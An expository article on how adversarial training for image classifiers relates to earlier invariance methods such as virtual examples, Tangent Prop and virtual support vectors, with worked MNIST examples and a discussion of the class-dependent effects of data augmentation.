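# Adversarial training as a successor to training on virtual examples for invariance

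## Background: teaching a classifier what to ignore

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input, within fixed limits, in the way that most harms the current classifier's performance, and the classifier then trains on the altered input with the original answer. The method dates from 2013 and 2014, but it resembles an older one. Since about 1990, researchers had trained classifiers of print and handwriting on slightly shifted, rotated or blurred copies of their examples to teach them to ignore such changes. How far the newer method continues the older one matters in practice, because the older one was meant to raise accuracy on ordinary inputs, while adversarial training often lowers it.

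### One digit, moved by one pixel

MNIST is a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, used as a test bed since the 1990s. A computer stores an image of a 3, for example, as a list x of 784 numbers, one for each of its 28 × 28 pixels, from 0 for blank paper to 1 for full ink. A classifier f is a function that turns such a list into a guess about the label y, here one of the ten digits. Most modern classifiers give each digit a probability, and the guess is the digit with the highest one.

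The loss, L(f(x), y), measures how bad a classifier's guess is during training. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If the correct label is "3", a probability of 0.90 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. To lower the loss, the training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's internal parameters, which measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter grows. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input. It then has one entry per pixel, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that pixel darkened slightly while the parameters stayed fixed.

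Shifting the 3 one pixel to the right is label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer is still 3. Invariance means that a classifier's output stays the same when its input changes in a specified way, such as by this shift. The transformation set S(x) contains all the versions of x that the classifier is supposed to treat like x. If S(x) allows shifts of at most one pixel horizontally, vertically or both, it has nine members, including x itself. People have to supply S(x) from what they know about digits, because it can't be determined from a single list of 784 numbers.

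One can also specify harmless changes by their size, which a norm measures. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. All inputs within distance ε of x form a norm ball around x.

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmless, as the shifted 3 shows. Suppose the shift turns 64 pixels from background to ink or back. Its ℓ∞ size is then 1, the largest possible, and its ℓ2 size is √64 = 8. A grey haze that changes each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.25 and an ℓ2 size of 0.25 × √784 = 7. The haze is smaller by both norms, although a person would see it at once and might miss the shift. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) objected to both norms on this ground in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. They noted that even after careful alignment, one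 differing pixel along a strong edge can push the ℓ∞ distance between two very similar images to its maximum.

### The loss at a point, on average and at worst

Given an example x with label y and a set S(x), a training algorithm can try to lower any of these quantities:

- the loss at the input itself: L(f(x), y)
- the average loss over the set: the mean of L(f(x′), y) for x′ in S(x)
- the worst loss in the set: the maximum of L(f(x′), y) for x′ in S(x)

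Suppose the classifier has a loss of 0.1 on eight of the nine shifted versions of the 3, and a loss of 3 on the last. The average loss is (8 × 0.1 + 3) / 9, or about 0.42, and the maximum is 3. The average can never exceed the maximum, so an algorithm that pushes the maximum down also caps the average. But the maximum can be high even when the average is low, especially in a large set, because one bad copy among a million adds almost nothing to the average.

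A virtual example is a transformed copy of a real training example that keeps the original label because the transformation is known to preserve it. Training on virtual examples lowers an estimate of the average loss over S(x). The designer decides how to make the copies beforehand, without looking at the classifier's errors.

Tangent Prop, a method from 1991, is also an averaging method, but it uses a penalty instead of transformed copies. It penalizes changes in the classifier's output along tangent vectors, the directions in which x starts to move under a very small transformation. It therefore acts on the part of S(x) closest to x.

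Adversarial training tries to minimize the model's maximum loss over a set of allowed alterations of each input, usually a norm ball around it. Checking every point in the ball is impossible, so an algorithm follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to look for an adversarial example. An adversarial example is an altered input, chosen from the allowed set using the model, that makes the model err.

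Moving from virtual examples to adversarial training changes both the set and what the algorithm does with it, although either can change without the other.

| Allowed set | Average over the set | Maximum over the set |
|---|---|---|
| Known transformations of x | Virtual examples; Tangent Prop, close to x | Training on the most harmful known copy |
| Norm ball around x | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |

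Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, ran a comparison along the bottom row of this table, allowing every MNIST pixel to change by up to 0.25. A network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples. Training with random noise from the same range did not help, with an error of 90.4%, but adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. They argued that random noise pushes the classifier's internal sums up about as often as down, so in many cases it makes the example no harder. The 17.9% was measured with the same kind of quick one-step attack that supplied the training examples. This is an easy test by later standards, but training with noise failed even this test.

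For the top row, Rozsa and colleagues generated a million altered digits with small random geometric transformations and noise, and tested three networks on them. Only about 2.2% fooled a network. A rate this low keeps the average loss low and makes blind sampling an inefficient way to find hard cases. It doesn't show how badly a network does on the worst copy of any particular digit.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version of the template. It starts from the worst expected loss over a set of possible data distributions. Data augmentation, the current name for adding altered copies to the training data, relaxes this maximum to an expectation over sampled alterations, while adversarial training addresses the maximum explicitly. The paper's maximum is over whole distributions, whereas adversarial training usually picks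 a separate worst case for each input, but the same distinction between average and maximum applies in both cases.

### From distorted print to adversarial examples

*Anatomy of a Page Reader* (Baird, 1990) describes an experimental system at AT&T Bell Laboratories for reading printed pages in many scripts. Because labelled samples were scarce, a pseudo-random generator produced any number of distorted versions from one or more images of a symbol. Using it, one person built a classifier for two Tibetan fonts of over 400 symbols each in less than two weeks, starting from one sample image per symbol. Baird's patent on such a generator, *Generation and use of defective images in image analysis*, lists distortions including blur, skew, stretching and sideways displacement by up to half a pixel, all of which model what printers and scanners do to a page.

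Also in 1990, Yaser Abu-Mostafa of the California Institute of Technology published a first paper on learning from "hints", known properties of the function that a network is to learn. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) extended the idea from invariances to hints of any kind. To teach shift invariance, the algorithm draws an input x and a shifted version x′ and assigns the current model g an error of (g(x) − g(x′))². This is output matching, which penalizes the difference between two outputs and needs no label. The method averages the error over sampled pairs. One of its schedules always works next on the hint that the model currently satisfies worst, which is a maximum over hints rather than over altered copies of an input. Abu-Mostafa's later review, *Hints*, used "virtual examples" for the samples that represent a hint, a wider sense than the labelled copies defined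 above.

Simard, Victorri and colleagues proposed Tangent Prop in 1991 because they were dissatisfied with training on distorted copies. *Tangent Prop* cited Baird's work, called this approach the "distortion model" and raised two objections to it. The user has to decide how strong the distortions should be and how many copies to make. More seriously, the copies are so similar to the originals that each adds very little information, which makes learning slow. The paper illustrated the tangent vector with an image of a 3. Rotating the image traces a curve through the space of images, and the tangent vector is the direction of that curve at the original.

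In 1996 Bernhard Schölkopf, Christopher Burges and Vladimir Vapnik introduced the virtual support vector method, which makes transformed copies of only the training examples that determine a support vector machine's boundary between classes.

The term "adversarial examples" came from research on deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. For every network and sample they studied, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. A network still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise so strong that people could hardly read them, but far smaller changes chosen for the network made it fail every time. They also trained on adversarial examples, which brought the test error of a small MNIST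 network below 1.2%, against 1.6% with ordinary regularization, though the gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers as well.

Szegedy and colleagues criticized ordinary distorted copies for being highly correlated and for coming from the same distribution throughout training, a complaint that closely matches the one from 1991. They proposed a different remedy, which was to generate copies based on the model's current weaknesses. They compared this to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice of retraining on the examples that a model gets wrong. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues made the search fast enough for routine training by replacing the long optimization with a single gradient step. They described the procedure as minimizing the worst-case error. They distinguished it from ordinary augmentation because shifted images are likely to turn up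 in the test set, whereas adversarial examples are unlikely to occur naturally and are used to expose flaws in the model.

### In what sense a descendant

The best-known comparison of adversarial training with virtual examples comes from one of the inventors of virtual support vectors. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) called procedures for adversarial training "similar in spirit" to the old methods of making classifiers invariant with virtual examples. The remark concludes an argument about human perception. Classifiers and people are robust to different changes, so with a measure of each kind of robustness, one could search for the change that affects the classifier most and a person least. Without a measure of human robustness, current methods use a norm ball instead, which Schölkopf regards as a crude approximation. Like S(x) in the older work, the ball defines which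 changes should make no difference.

*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (Roth, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) begins its account of robust learning with virtual examples, made by transformations that leave the output unchanged. It then replaces these examples with a gradient penalty, a term in the loss that grows with the model's sensitivity to its input.

Calling adversarial training a descendant of these methods could mean that they influenced its development, that it shares their mathematics, or that it is analogous to them, and each claim needs its own evidence.

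Tangent Prop's citation of Baird documents that it took the idea from his work. There is little evidence that adversarial training took the idea from earlier researchers. Neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues cite Baird, Abu-Mostafa, Tangent Prop or virtual support vectors. They may still have known of this work, and distorting training images was routine by 2013. Szegedy and colleagues' paper from that year cites two image-recognition systems that did so. If there was influence, it probably came through that common practice. In 2016, Rozsa and colleagues made the connection in retrospect, naming training on perturbed inputs as the oldest work related to their own.

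Two methods share mathematics if one formula covers both, or if one turns into the other under stated assumptions. Such results exist within the older family. Leen showed in 1994 that adding transformed inputs to the training data is equivalent to keeping the original data and adding a regularizer. The regularizer's first term penalizes the average squared change in the output, much as Abu-Mostafa's invariance hint does. Virtual examples and adversarial training are loosely connected, since both use a loss over an allowed set, but they differ in the set and in the operation applied to it.

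In the 2019 remark, Schölkopf claims only an analogy, meaning that the methods share a purpose and follow a similar procedure. He gives no derivation and does not say who learned from whom. The resemblance also does not settle whether the benefits of the older methods, especially their gains in accuracy, carry over to adversarial training.

### The steps of the task

Anyone who wants a classifier to ignore certain changes must first choose the changes. Training can then penalize the classifier's response along known directions, add altered copies of the examples, or use only the most harmful copy from a known set. It can also search a norm ball for the worst change, or replace that search with a gradient penalty. The trained classifier must then be tested for two opposite faults. It may still react to changes that do not matter, or it may keep its answer when the correct answer has changed,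 which is excessive invariance. Training can also lower standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right, which raises the questions of why this happens and how to reduce the loss. Language models involve the same choices, with text in place of pixels.

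## Choosing the changes the classifier should ignore

A designer can specify the transformation set S(x) from knowledge of the task or by a distance alone. A designer who knows the task can list the operations that the classifier should ignore. *Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) used twenty operations for handwritten digits: shifts by one or two pixels, rotations by 10 degrees either way, and slight scaling and shearing, which slants the image. For spam filters, the paper proposed edits such as turning "Viagra" into "V1agra". This approach requires only a program that can produce the altered copies, not a formula for S(x).

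To define a norm ball, the designer picks only a norm and a radius ε. The same definition works for digits, photographs and sound, but it doesn't determine how large ε can be before the correct answer changes.

The two approaches can also be combined. In their spam experiment, Teo and colleagues described each email by more than 200,000 word counts and let a limited number of these counts shrink or grow by a factor such as 0.5 or 1.5. The set of allowed changes has about as many dimensions as a ball, but its shape is based on knowledge of how spammers vary their wording.

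### Six directions or 784

Shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting a flat image all move each point (u, v) to a point of the form (au + bv + e, cu + dv + f), so six numbers determine the change. In *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020) build all such changes from six generators, or elementary motions: translation along each axis, rotation, scaling along each axis, and shearing. Leen also counted six parameters in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning* (1994).

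Applying these transformations to one MNIST digit produces a surface of at most six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, whereas a norm ball extends in all 784 dimensions. On average, only 6/784 (0.8%) of a random direction's squared length lies along the six tangent directions, so random noise hardly tests a classifier's response to rotation. Tangent Prop, by Simard and colleagues, has the opposite limitation, since it constrains the classifier's response only along the chosen directions.

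The surface also bends sharply. Simard, LeCun and Denker pointed out in 1992 that when a 3 moves upward, the middle pixel at its top turns from black to white three times as the strokes pass. Their paper, *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, proposed replacing the Euclidean distance with one that ignores small transformations that the designer chooses.

### A harmless shift outside the ball

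For example, six neighbouring pixels in one row of a digit might span a vertical stroke two pixels wide, with an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 0.25 around them.

| Version | Pixel values | Largest change | In the ball? | A shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
| A quarter pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0.75, 1, 0.25, 0 | 0.25 | Yes, at its edge | Yes |
| Faint speckle | 0.25, 0, 1, 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes, at its edge | No |

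The original values are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The quarter-pixel shift mixes each pixel with its left neighbour in the ratio 3 to 1. A shift of t pixels, for t up to 1, changes a pixel at a sharp edge by t, so this ball contains shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel. The full one-pixel shift changes such a pixel by four times the ball's radius. The speckle is inside the ball, although no shift produces it. Neither the ball nor the set of shifts contains the other, so a classifier can be invariant over one and still fail on the other.

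A bigger ball does not solve the problem. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so at ε = 1 the ball includes the shifted stroke but also every other possible image. Even at ε = 0.5, the ball around every digit includes the grey image with 0.5 at every pixel, so no classifier can give the right answer throughout all the balls.

### The label-preserving condition

S(x) is label-preserving only if every member has the same correct label as x. Suppose the correct label for some copy x′ differs from that for x, but the training data give x′ the label of x. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun prove in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022) that a model flexible enough to fit all its training data will then mislabel x′, an error that more training on the same copies cannot correct.

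One remedy is to change the label along with the input. *Approximate label symmetries improve data efficiency* (2026) does this when predicting the energy of water molecules. Mirror reflection preserves that energy only approximately, so the paper adjusts the labels of the reflected training points.

Most invariances in classification hold only near x or only for some classes. Teo and colleagues give examples of both. A 6 that turns too far becomes a 9, and a substitution plus an insertion can turn "Viagra" into "diagram". Horizontal mirroring suits a 0 or an 8 but not a 2, so S(x) may have to depend on the label as well as the input. They also let a designer penalize mistakes less on extreme versions, such as a badly overexposed photograph, so membership in S(x) can be a matter of degree.

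A single range for all classes is therefore a compromise. In an example from *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024), a shared range of rotations has to run from −150 to 150 degrees to cover the 8s in the data, but rotations that large turn other digits into shapes that never occur there.

### Whole orbits and small local sets

Much of the theory of invariance assumes the transformations form a group. A group contains the inverse of each of its members and the result of applying any two in succession. All rotations together form a group, but rotations of at most 10 degrees do not, because two of them can add up to 20 degrees. The orbit of x is the set of everything the group can turn x into, so the orbit of a 6 under rotation includes a 9.

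Even if each allowed change is small, the classifier can end up treating a 6 as a 9 unless the designer requires invariance only around real examples. If the classifier kept its answer whenever any image turned by 10 degrees, eighteen turns would give a 6 and a 9 the same answer. Norm balls have the same problem, since small steps through meaningless images connect any digit to any other. In *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022) therefore require stability only on inputs that the data can produce, and give common inputs more weight. They also note that the usual augmentations do not form a group.

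The benefit of a larger set of changes is easier to analyse when the set is a group. Chen, Dobriban and Lee, in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2020), treat augmentation as averaging over orbits. Averaging removes the part of an estimate's variance that comes from how each example happens to be turned or placed. It adds no bias if the data are exactly invariant, but it does if they are only approximately invariant. A larger group generally removes more variance but may add more bias, so the largest set is not necessarily the best.

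The designer doesn't have to use every member of a large group, at least when accuracy is the goal. *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves for classical regression and density estimation that a small random subset of the group gives the full statistical benefit on average. But for sufficiently flexible models, augmentation achieves exact invariance only by averaging over the whole group.

### Classes that lose while the average gains

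Random cropping, a standard augmentation for photographs, cuts a random part out of each training image and enlarges it to full size. Balestriero and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They varied the smallest share of the image that a crop could keep from 100% down to 8%, and trained 20 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, at each setting. Stronger cropping raised the average accuracy, but accuracy on the class "academic gown" fell from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" from 68% to 46%.

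Their explanation is that the same crop preserves the label for some classes but not for others. They tested six pretrained networks on cropped images. On average, crops seemed to keep their label until less than 30% of the picture remained. Some classes were still recognizable at 8%, while others became harder to recognize at about 50%.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that involves no transformations, also harmed some classes. In the paper's statistical test at 95% confidence, cropping failed to raise ResNet-50's accuracy on 4.5% of the classes, and weight decay failed on 30.3%. The figure for cropping was lower for two other networks, at 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

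Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, attributed much of the harm to ImageNet's labels. Many photographs show several objects, and some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same. The team rescored the networks with labels that accept any plausible answer. Average accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes had dropped by 5 percentage points under the original labels, but by only 1 point under the new ones. Part of that improvement is a selection effect, since the team had picked these classes for their losses under the original labels. A count over all classes is fairer, and it shows that 83 classes lost more than 4 points under the original labels and 37 did under the new ones, so the labels explain only part of the harm.

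Much of what remained came from overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so a network trained on such crops learns to label wheels "car". This explains why, in the earlier paper, Balestriero and colleagues found that the harmed classes still lost accuracy after they stopped cropping images of those classes. In this example, they would have stopped cropping images of wheels, but the crops of cars were causing the errors.

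Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes that the network had begun to name wrongly more often. For each of these they chose the cropping strength with the fewest total mistakes, counting both missed members and false alarms. They compared several policies on ResNet-50:

| Cropping policy | Accuracy, all classes | Accuracy, 50 harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for all (crops keep at least 8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% |
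| Mild for all (crops keep at least 60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted for the 50 classes with the most new false alarms | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The adjusted policy recovers nearly half of the gap between strong and mild cropping and lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points. By the paper's definitions, the mistake counts used to set the policy come from the same validation images as the accuracies, which may make the result look better than it is. Even so, the comparison shows that a designer can't judge S(x) one class at a time, because altered images of cars must still show cars and must also differ from ordinary images of wheels.

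Later work found the effect in other settings and disputed how much of it augmentation causes. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, cropped small images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST collection. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crop removed 36% of the height and width. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the crop removed 10%, and was near zero when it removed 43%. A vision transformer was more robust or behaved differently. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines the same question for methods that combine several training images into one.

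Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) argue in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* that maximizing the average generally produces unequal accuracy, with or without augmentation. With ordinary training on ImageNet, cropping narrowed the range of class accuracies by 3 points. On four smaller datasets it widened the range by 1 point or less, which was within or close to the variation between runs. These results are consistent with the earlier losses in accuracy, because the range can shrink while particular classes get worse. To reduce the inequality, they leave S(x) unchanged and give weak classes more weight in the loss. On ImageNet this raised accuracy on the worst tenth of classes slightly, from 35.9% to 36.7%.

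### Learning the set from data

If the right range of a transformation is hard to guess, an algorithm can try to learn it. Benton and colleagues proposed Augerino, which learns the range together with the classifier. For rotations, it turns each training image by a random angle between −θ and θ and adjusts both θ and the network to lower the loss. Lowering the loss alone could favour a narrow range, since images that are rotated less are easier to fit, so Augerino adds a small reward for a larger θ. This reward widens the range as long as the extra rotations are harmless and the loss stays flat. The widening stops once rotations start to change labels, because the loss then rises steeply.

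On digits that already appeared at every angle, Augerino learned the full range of rotations and reached 98.9% test accuracy. On cartoon figures whose label depended on whether they were upright or upside down, it learned a range of about 45 degrees in either direction. When the task was to report the rotation of a face, it learned no invariance. These tests checked whether the method could recover a known invariance built into the data, which is easier than finding an unknown one. The result also depends on the reward term. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) presents AugNet, a similar method that found the correct angle with its own reward term but missed it with Augerino's.

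Augerino applies one range to every input, which brings back the problem of the 6 and the 2. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) proposes learning a separate distribution for each class. *Self-Supervised Detection of Perfect and Partial Input-Dependent Symmetries* (2023) tests a method on digits with no rotation for 0, up to 18 degrees for 1, up to 36 for 2, and so on. The method recovers these ranges. *RECON* (2025) estimates the typical orientation of each group of similar images, so it can distinguish 6s from 9s, unlike a fully rotation-symmetric network.

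Hounie and colleagues learn how much to use each transformation, but the user still supplies the list of transformations and sets a limit on the loss for transformed copies. Training minimizes the ordinary loss subject to this limit. The algorithm gives the copies more weight while their loss exceeds the limit and less weight once it no longer does. It also tends to pick transformations that currently cause a high loss.

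With a wide list of transformations, preferring copies with high loss gave 97.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against 97.46% for a method that draws from the same list at random. On photographs of house numbers it did slightly worse than the random method, at 98.01% against 98.11%. Preferring high loss may be risky there because the list allowed rotations of up to 135 degrees, and a copy that has become a different digit also causes a high loss. Without further information, the algorithm cannot distinguish such a mislabelled copy from a difficult one.

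### A checklist for a proposed set

- Generate the largest allowed changes for every class, including combinations, and have people label the results without seeing the originals.
- Look for altered members of one class that resemble ordinary members of another.
- For a norm ball, measure some known changes. If a harmless shift lies outside the ball, training on the ball does not directly cover that shift. If a change of label lies inside, ε is too large for that input.
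- Where the data allow it, test a proposed symmetry statistically. *Testing for Geometric Invariance and Equivariance* (2022) describes a test that correctly rejected mirroring for the digits 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. It accepted rotations for all seven, 6 and 9 included, so a pass is weak evidence.
- Train at several strengths and record accuracy for each class. Angelakis and Rass start with coarse steps and few repetitions, then refine the interesting ranges, which took 112 models where the original procedure would have taken 1,860.
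- If that is too expensive, follow Kirichenko and colleagues and train one extra model with milder augmentation. Compare missed members and false alarms class by class.
- Rescore apparent losses with labels that accept every plausible answer before changing the set.

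## Penalizing the response along known directions: Tangent Prop

Tangent Prop encourages a classifier to keep its output constant within the S(x) a designer has chosen. It measures how fast the network's output changes as an input begins to move within S(x), and adds the square of that rate to the loss.

### From a rotated digit to a penalty

Simard and colleagues start with a transformation that depends on one number, such as the rotation of a 16 × 16 digit by an angle α. They write s(α, x) for the rotated image, so s(0, x) = x. The tangent vector t is the derivative of s(α, x) with respect to α at α = 0. To approximate it, a program rotates the image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original pixel by pixel and divides by the angle. The result is an image whose values are positive where the rotation adds ink and negative where it removes ink.

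The two-pixel stroke from the earlier example shows the arithmetic for a shift to the right. The last row contains invented slopes, which are how fast a network's output for "3" rises as each pixel darkens.

| Quantity | Six neighbouring pixels |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| A quarter pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0.75, 1, 0.25, 0 |
| Difference | 0, 0, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0 |
| Tangent vector (difference ÷ 0.25) | 0, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 |
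| Slope of the output at each pixel | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.5 |

Multiplying the last two rows pixel by pixel and adding the products gives 0.4 × (−1) + (−0.1) × 1 = −0.5. As the stroke begins to move right, the output falls at a rate of 0.5 per pixel of shift. Tangent Prop squares this rate, multiplies the result, 0.25, by a weight, and adds it to the loss. Training can remove this penalty by making the slopes at the third and fifth pixels equal, and neither has to be zero.

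Simple interpolation between pixels, as in the table, gives the curve of shifted images a corner at the original. A shift to the left has the tangent 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, which is not the reverse of the one above. Simard and colleagues therefore smooth the curve by blurring the image slightly with a Gaussian filter. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998), a longer account by the same four people, adds that the amount of blur controls how local the invariance is. The tangent of a blurrier image stays accurate for larger transformations.

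A real network has several outputs, so its slopes form a table, the Jacobian J(x), with one row per output and one column per pixel. For ten digits and 256 pixels, the table has 2,560 entries, but the penalty depends only on the ten numbers in the product J(x)t, which are the rates at which the outputs change as the digit begins to turn.

One extra forward pass yields these ten numbers without computing the whole Jacobian. In the ordinary pass, each unit computes a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs σ(a), where σ is a smooth S-shaped function. The extra pass takes the tangent vector as input instead of the image. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its new inputs with the same weights, then multiplies it by σ′(a), the slope of σ at the value of a from the ordinary pass. The last layer outputs J(x)t.

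With tangent vectors t₁, t₂ and so on for the chosen transformations, training minimizes

E + μ Σₓ Σᵢ ‖J(x) tᵢ(x)‖²

where E is the ordinary loss summed over the training examples, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. A backward pass then finds the change in each weight that lowers this total. If the designer knows that the output should change at some rate Kᵢ(x) instead of staying constant, the penalty becomes ‖Kᵢ(x) − J(x)tᵢ(x)‖². The version for invariance uses no labels, so it can also apply to unlabelled examples. The trained network classifies as fast as an ordinary one, since only its weights differ.

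### Why a few directions are enough

Suppose the network has no response to two tangent vectors, so J(x)t₁ = 0 and J(x)t₂ = 0. Then J(x)(at₁ + bt₂) = aJ(x)t₁ + bJ(x)t₂ = 0 for any numbers a and b. The theory of Lie groups, which deals with smoothly varying families of transformations, shows that applying several small transformations in succession moves the image, to a first approximation, along the corresponding combination of tangent vectors. A network that does not respond to small horizontal and vertical shifts therefore does not respond to small diagonal ones either.

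Six tangent vectors cover every combination of small shifts, rotations, stretches and slants, whereas a grid of copies with three settings for each of the six transformations would need 3⁶ = 729 images per digit. The 1998 chapter adds a seventh tangent vector for line thickness, which varies with pen pressure.

In practice, training only brings the responses close to zero. If the responses to t₁ and t₂ have sizes r₁ and r₂, the response to at₁ + bt₂ can be as large as |a|r₁ + |b|r₂, so small remaining responses can add up when an image turns, shifts and stretches at once.

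### Digits and plateaus

In the 1991 paper, Simard and colleagues tested the method on 480 black-and-white handwritten digits. They set aside 160 for testing and trained on 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 of the rest, using tangent vectors for horizontal and vertical translation. The network had two hidden layers and 1,060 free parameters. Tangent Prop generalized better than ordinary backpropagation, the standard training algorithm. The test set was small, with each digit accounting for 0.6 percentage points of error. They also did not compare Tangent Prop with training on shifted copies, the method it was meant to improve on.

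That comparison came from a second experiment, on an artificial task. A network with one input, 20 hidden units and one output had to learn a function with three plateaus. One version trained on several points spread over each plateau, which stand in for distorted copies. The other trained on a single point per plateau, with a penalty on the network's slope at that point. Simard and colleagues tuned both versions to perform about as well as they could.

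The version with copies needed 8,000 sweeps through its training set to reach stable performance, and Tangent Prop needed 1,300. Each sweep took nine forward passes with copies and six with Tangent Prop, so the totals were 72,000 and 7,800 passes, a speedup of about nine times (the paper rounds it to ten). The result demonstrates the mechanism in one dimension but doesn't establish that the same speedup holds for images.

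### The case against distorted copies

The plateau task reflects both of the paper's objections to distorted copies. The first is that copies add little because they resemble their originals so closely. For a shift of size h, the average squared error includes the squared slope multiplied by roughly h², so with h = 0.1 the slope counts about a hundredth as much as the fit to the example itself. Raising the learning rate to compensate can make training on the originals unstable.

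The second objection is that training on copies offers no separate control over the strength of the invariance. A designer who wants stronger invariance can only enlarge the distortions, and large distortions may change the correct answer. Giving the copies more weight does not help much, because it also gives more weight to fitting the labels they share with the originals. In Tangent Prop, the penalty weight μ can be as large as necessary while the distortions stay infinitely small, and the plateau experiment used a very large penalty. This objection applies to labelled copies but not to output matching, which can also have its own weight.

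Simard and colleagues were more cautious about the computation required in the 1998 chapter. Each tangent vector needs its own forward and backward pass, and the tangent vectors add correlation to the training set, which was the original complaint about copies. They found that training converged faster if they used one tangent vector per example and rotated through the list. They also warned that the constraint is so strong that a network with too little capacity will not benefit from it, and acknowledged that there had been few experiments. They wrote that, to a first approximation, the method works like a much larger training set, so it adds nothing if the training set is already large enough.

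A recent application to particle physics fits this prediction. In *SEAL*, Hebbar, Madula and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize jets (sprays of particles) that come from top quarks. The answer should not depend on the observer's orientation or speed, and six tangent vectors describe changes in these, three for rotation and three for speed. With 16 million training jets, balanced accuracy on ordinary test jets was 0.891 without a penalty and 0.890 with the tangent penalty. The penalty helped outside the training range. When the team trained only on jets with a transverse momentum of up to 1 TeV, the network without a penalty deteriorated rapidly above about 1.5 TeV, while the penalized ones deteriorated less.

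Hebbar and colleagues also tried output matching with randomly chosen, often large, changes of speed. At low penalty strengths, the tangent penalty gave better invariance to small changes, while output matching gave better invariance to large ones. Both methods doubled the time per training step, from 0.03 to 0.06 seconds, but did not change the finished network's running time. PELICAN, a network with the symmetry built into its architecture, took 0.4 seconds per training step and ran 40 times slower once trained, with an accuracy of 0.890. The study did not include training on labelled copies, so it does not settle the 1991 argument.

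### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine separates two classes of images by the sign of a score, w·x + b, where w contains one weight per pixel. Training finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes by minimizing ‖w‖² while keeping the score at least 1 for every training example in one class and at most −1 for every example in the other.

The Jacobian of this score is just w, so its response to a tangent vector is w·t. Schölkopf, Simard and colleagues, in *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels* (1997), therefore minimized, under the same conditions on the examples,

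(1 − γ)‖w‖² + γ Σᵢ (w·tᵢ)²

When γ = 0, this is the ordinary support vector machine. As γ approaches 1, w becomes as nearly orthogonal to the tangent vectors as the examples allow, so a shifted digit moves parallel to the decision boundary. An ordinary support vector program can solve the problem after a linear change of the inputs that shrinks the directions in which the tangent vectors are largest. The trained machine is no slower than an ordinary one, and adding more transformations hardly affects the training time.

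However, a single w has to suit every digit. One experiment used 5,000 training digits of 400 pixels each and two translations, which gave 10,000 tangent vectors. If these span all 400 dimensions, only w = 0 is orthogonal to them all, so any other w is a compromise. Schölkopf and colleagues applied the same change of input to a nonlinear machine and lowered its error from 4.0% to 3.6%, but at the strongest setting they reported, the error rose to 4.2%. Virtual support vectors, which are shifted copies of the training examples that determine the boundary, reached 2.8% on the same data.

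Chapelle and Schölkopf, in *Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines* (2001), then derived the penalty properly for the nonlinear case. A nonlinear machine maps each input to a much longer list of features and draws a flat boundary in that feature space, which is curved in the original space. The list is usually too long to write down, and the matrix that describes the tangent vectors in feature space is too large. One of their solutions needs only the dot products between pairs of tangent vectors. It is exact, but the table of products grows with every added transformation. The other relies on the fact that n training examples span at most n dimensions of the feature space. It describes each example by n coordinates and applies the linear method to those, but it can lose the part of a tangent vector that lies outside these dimensions.

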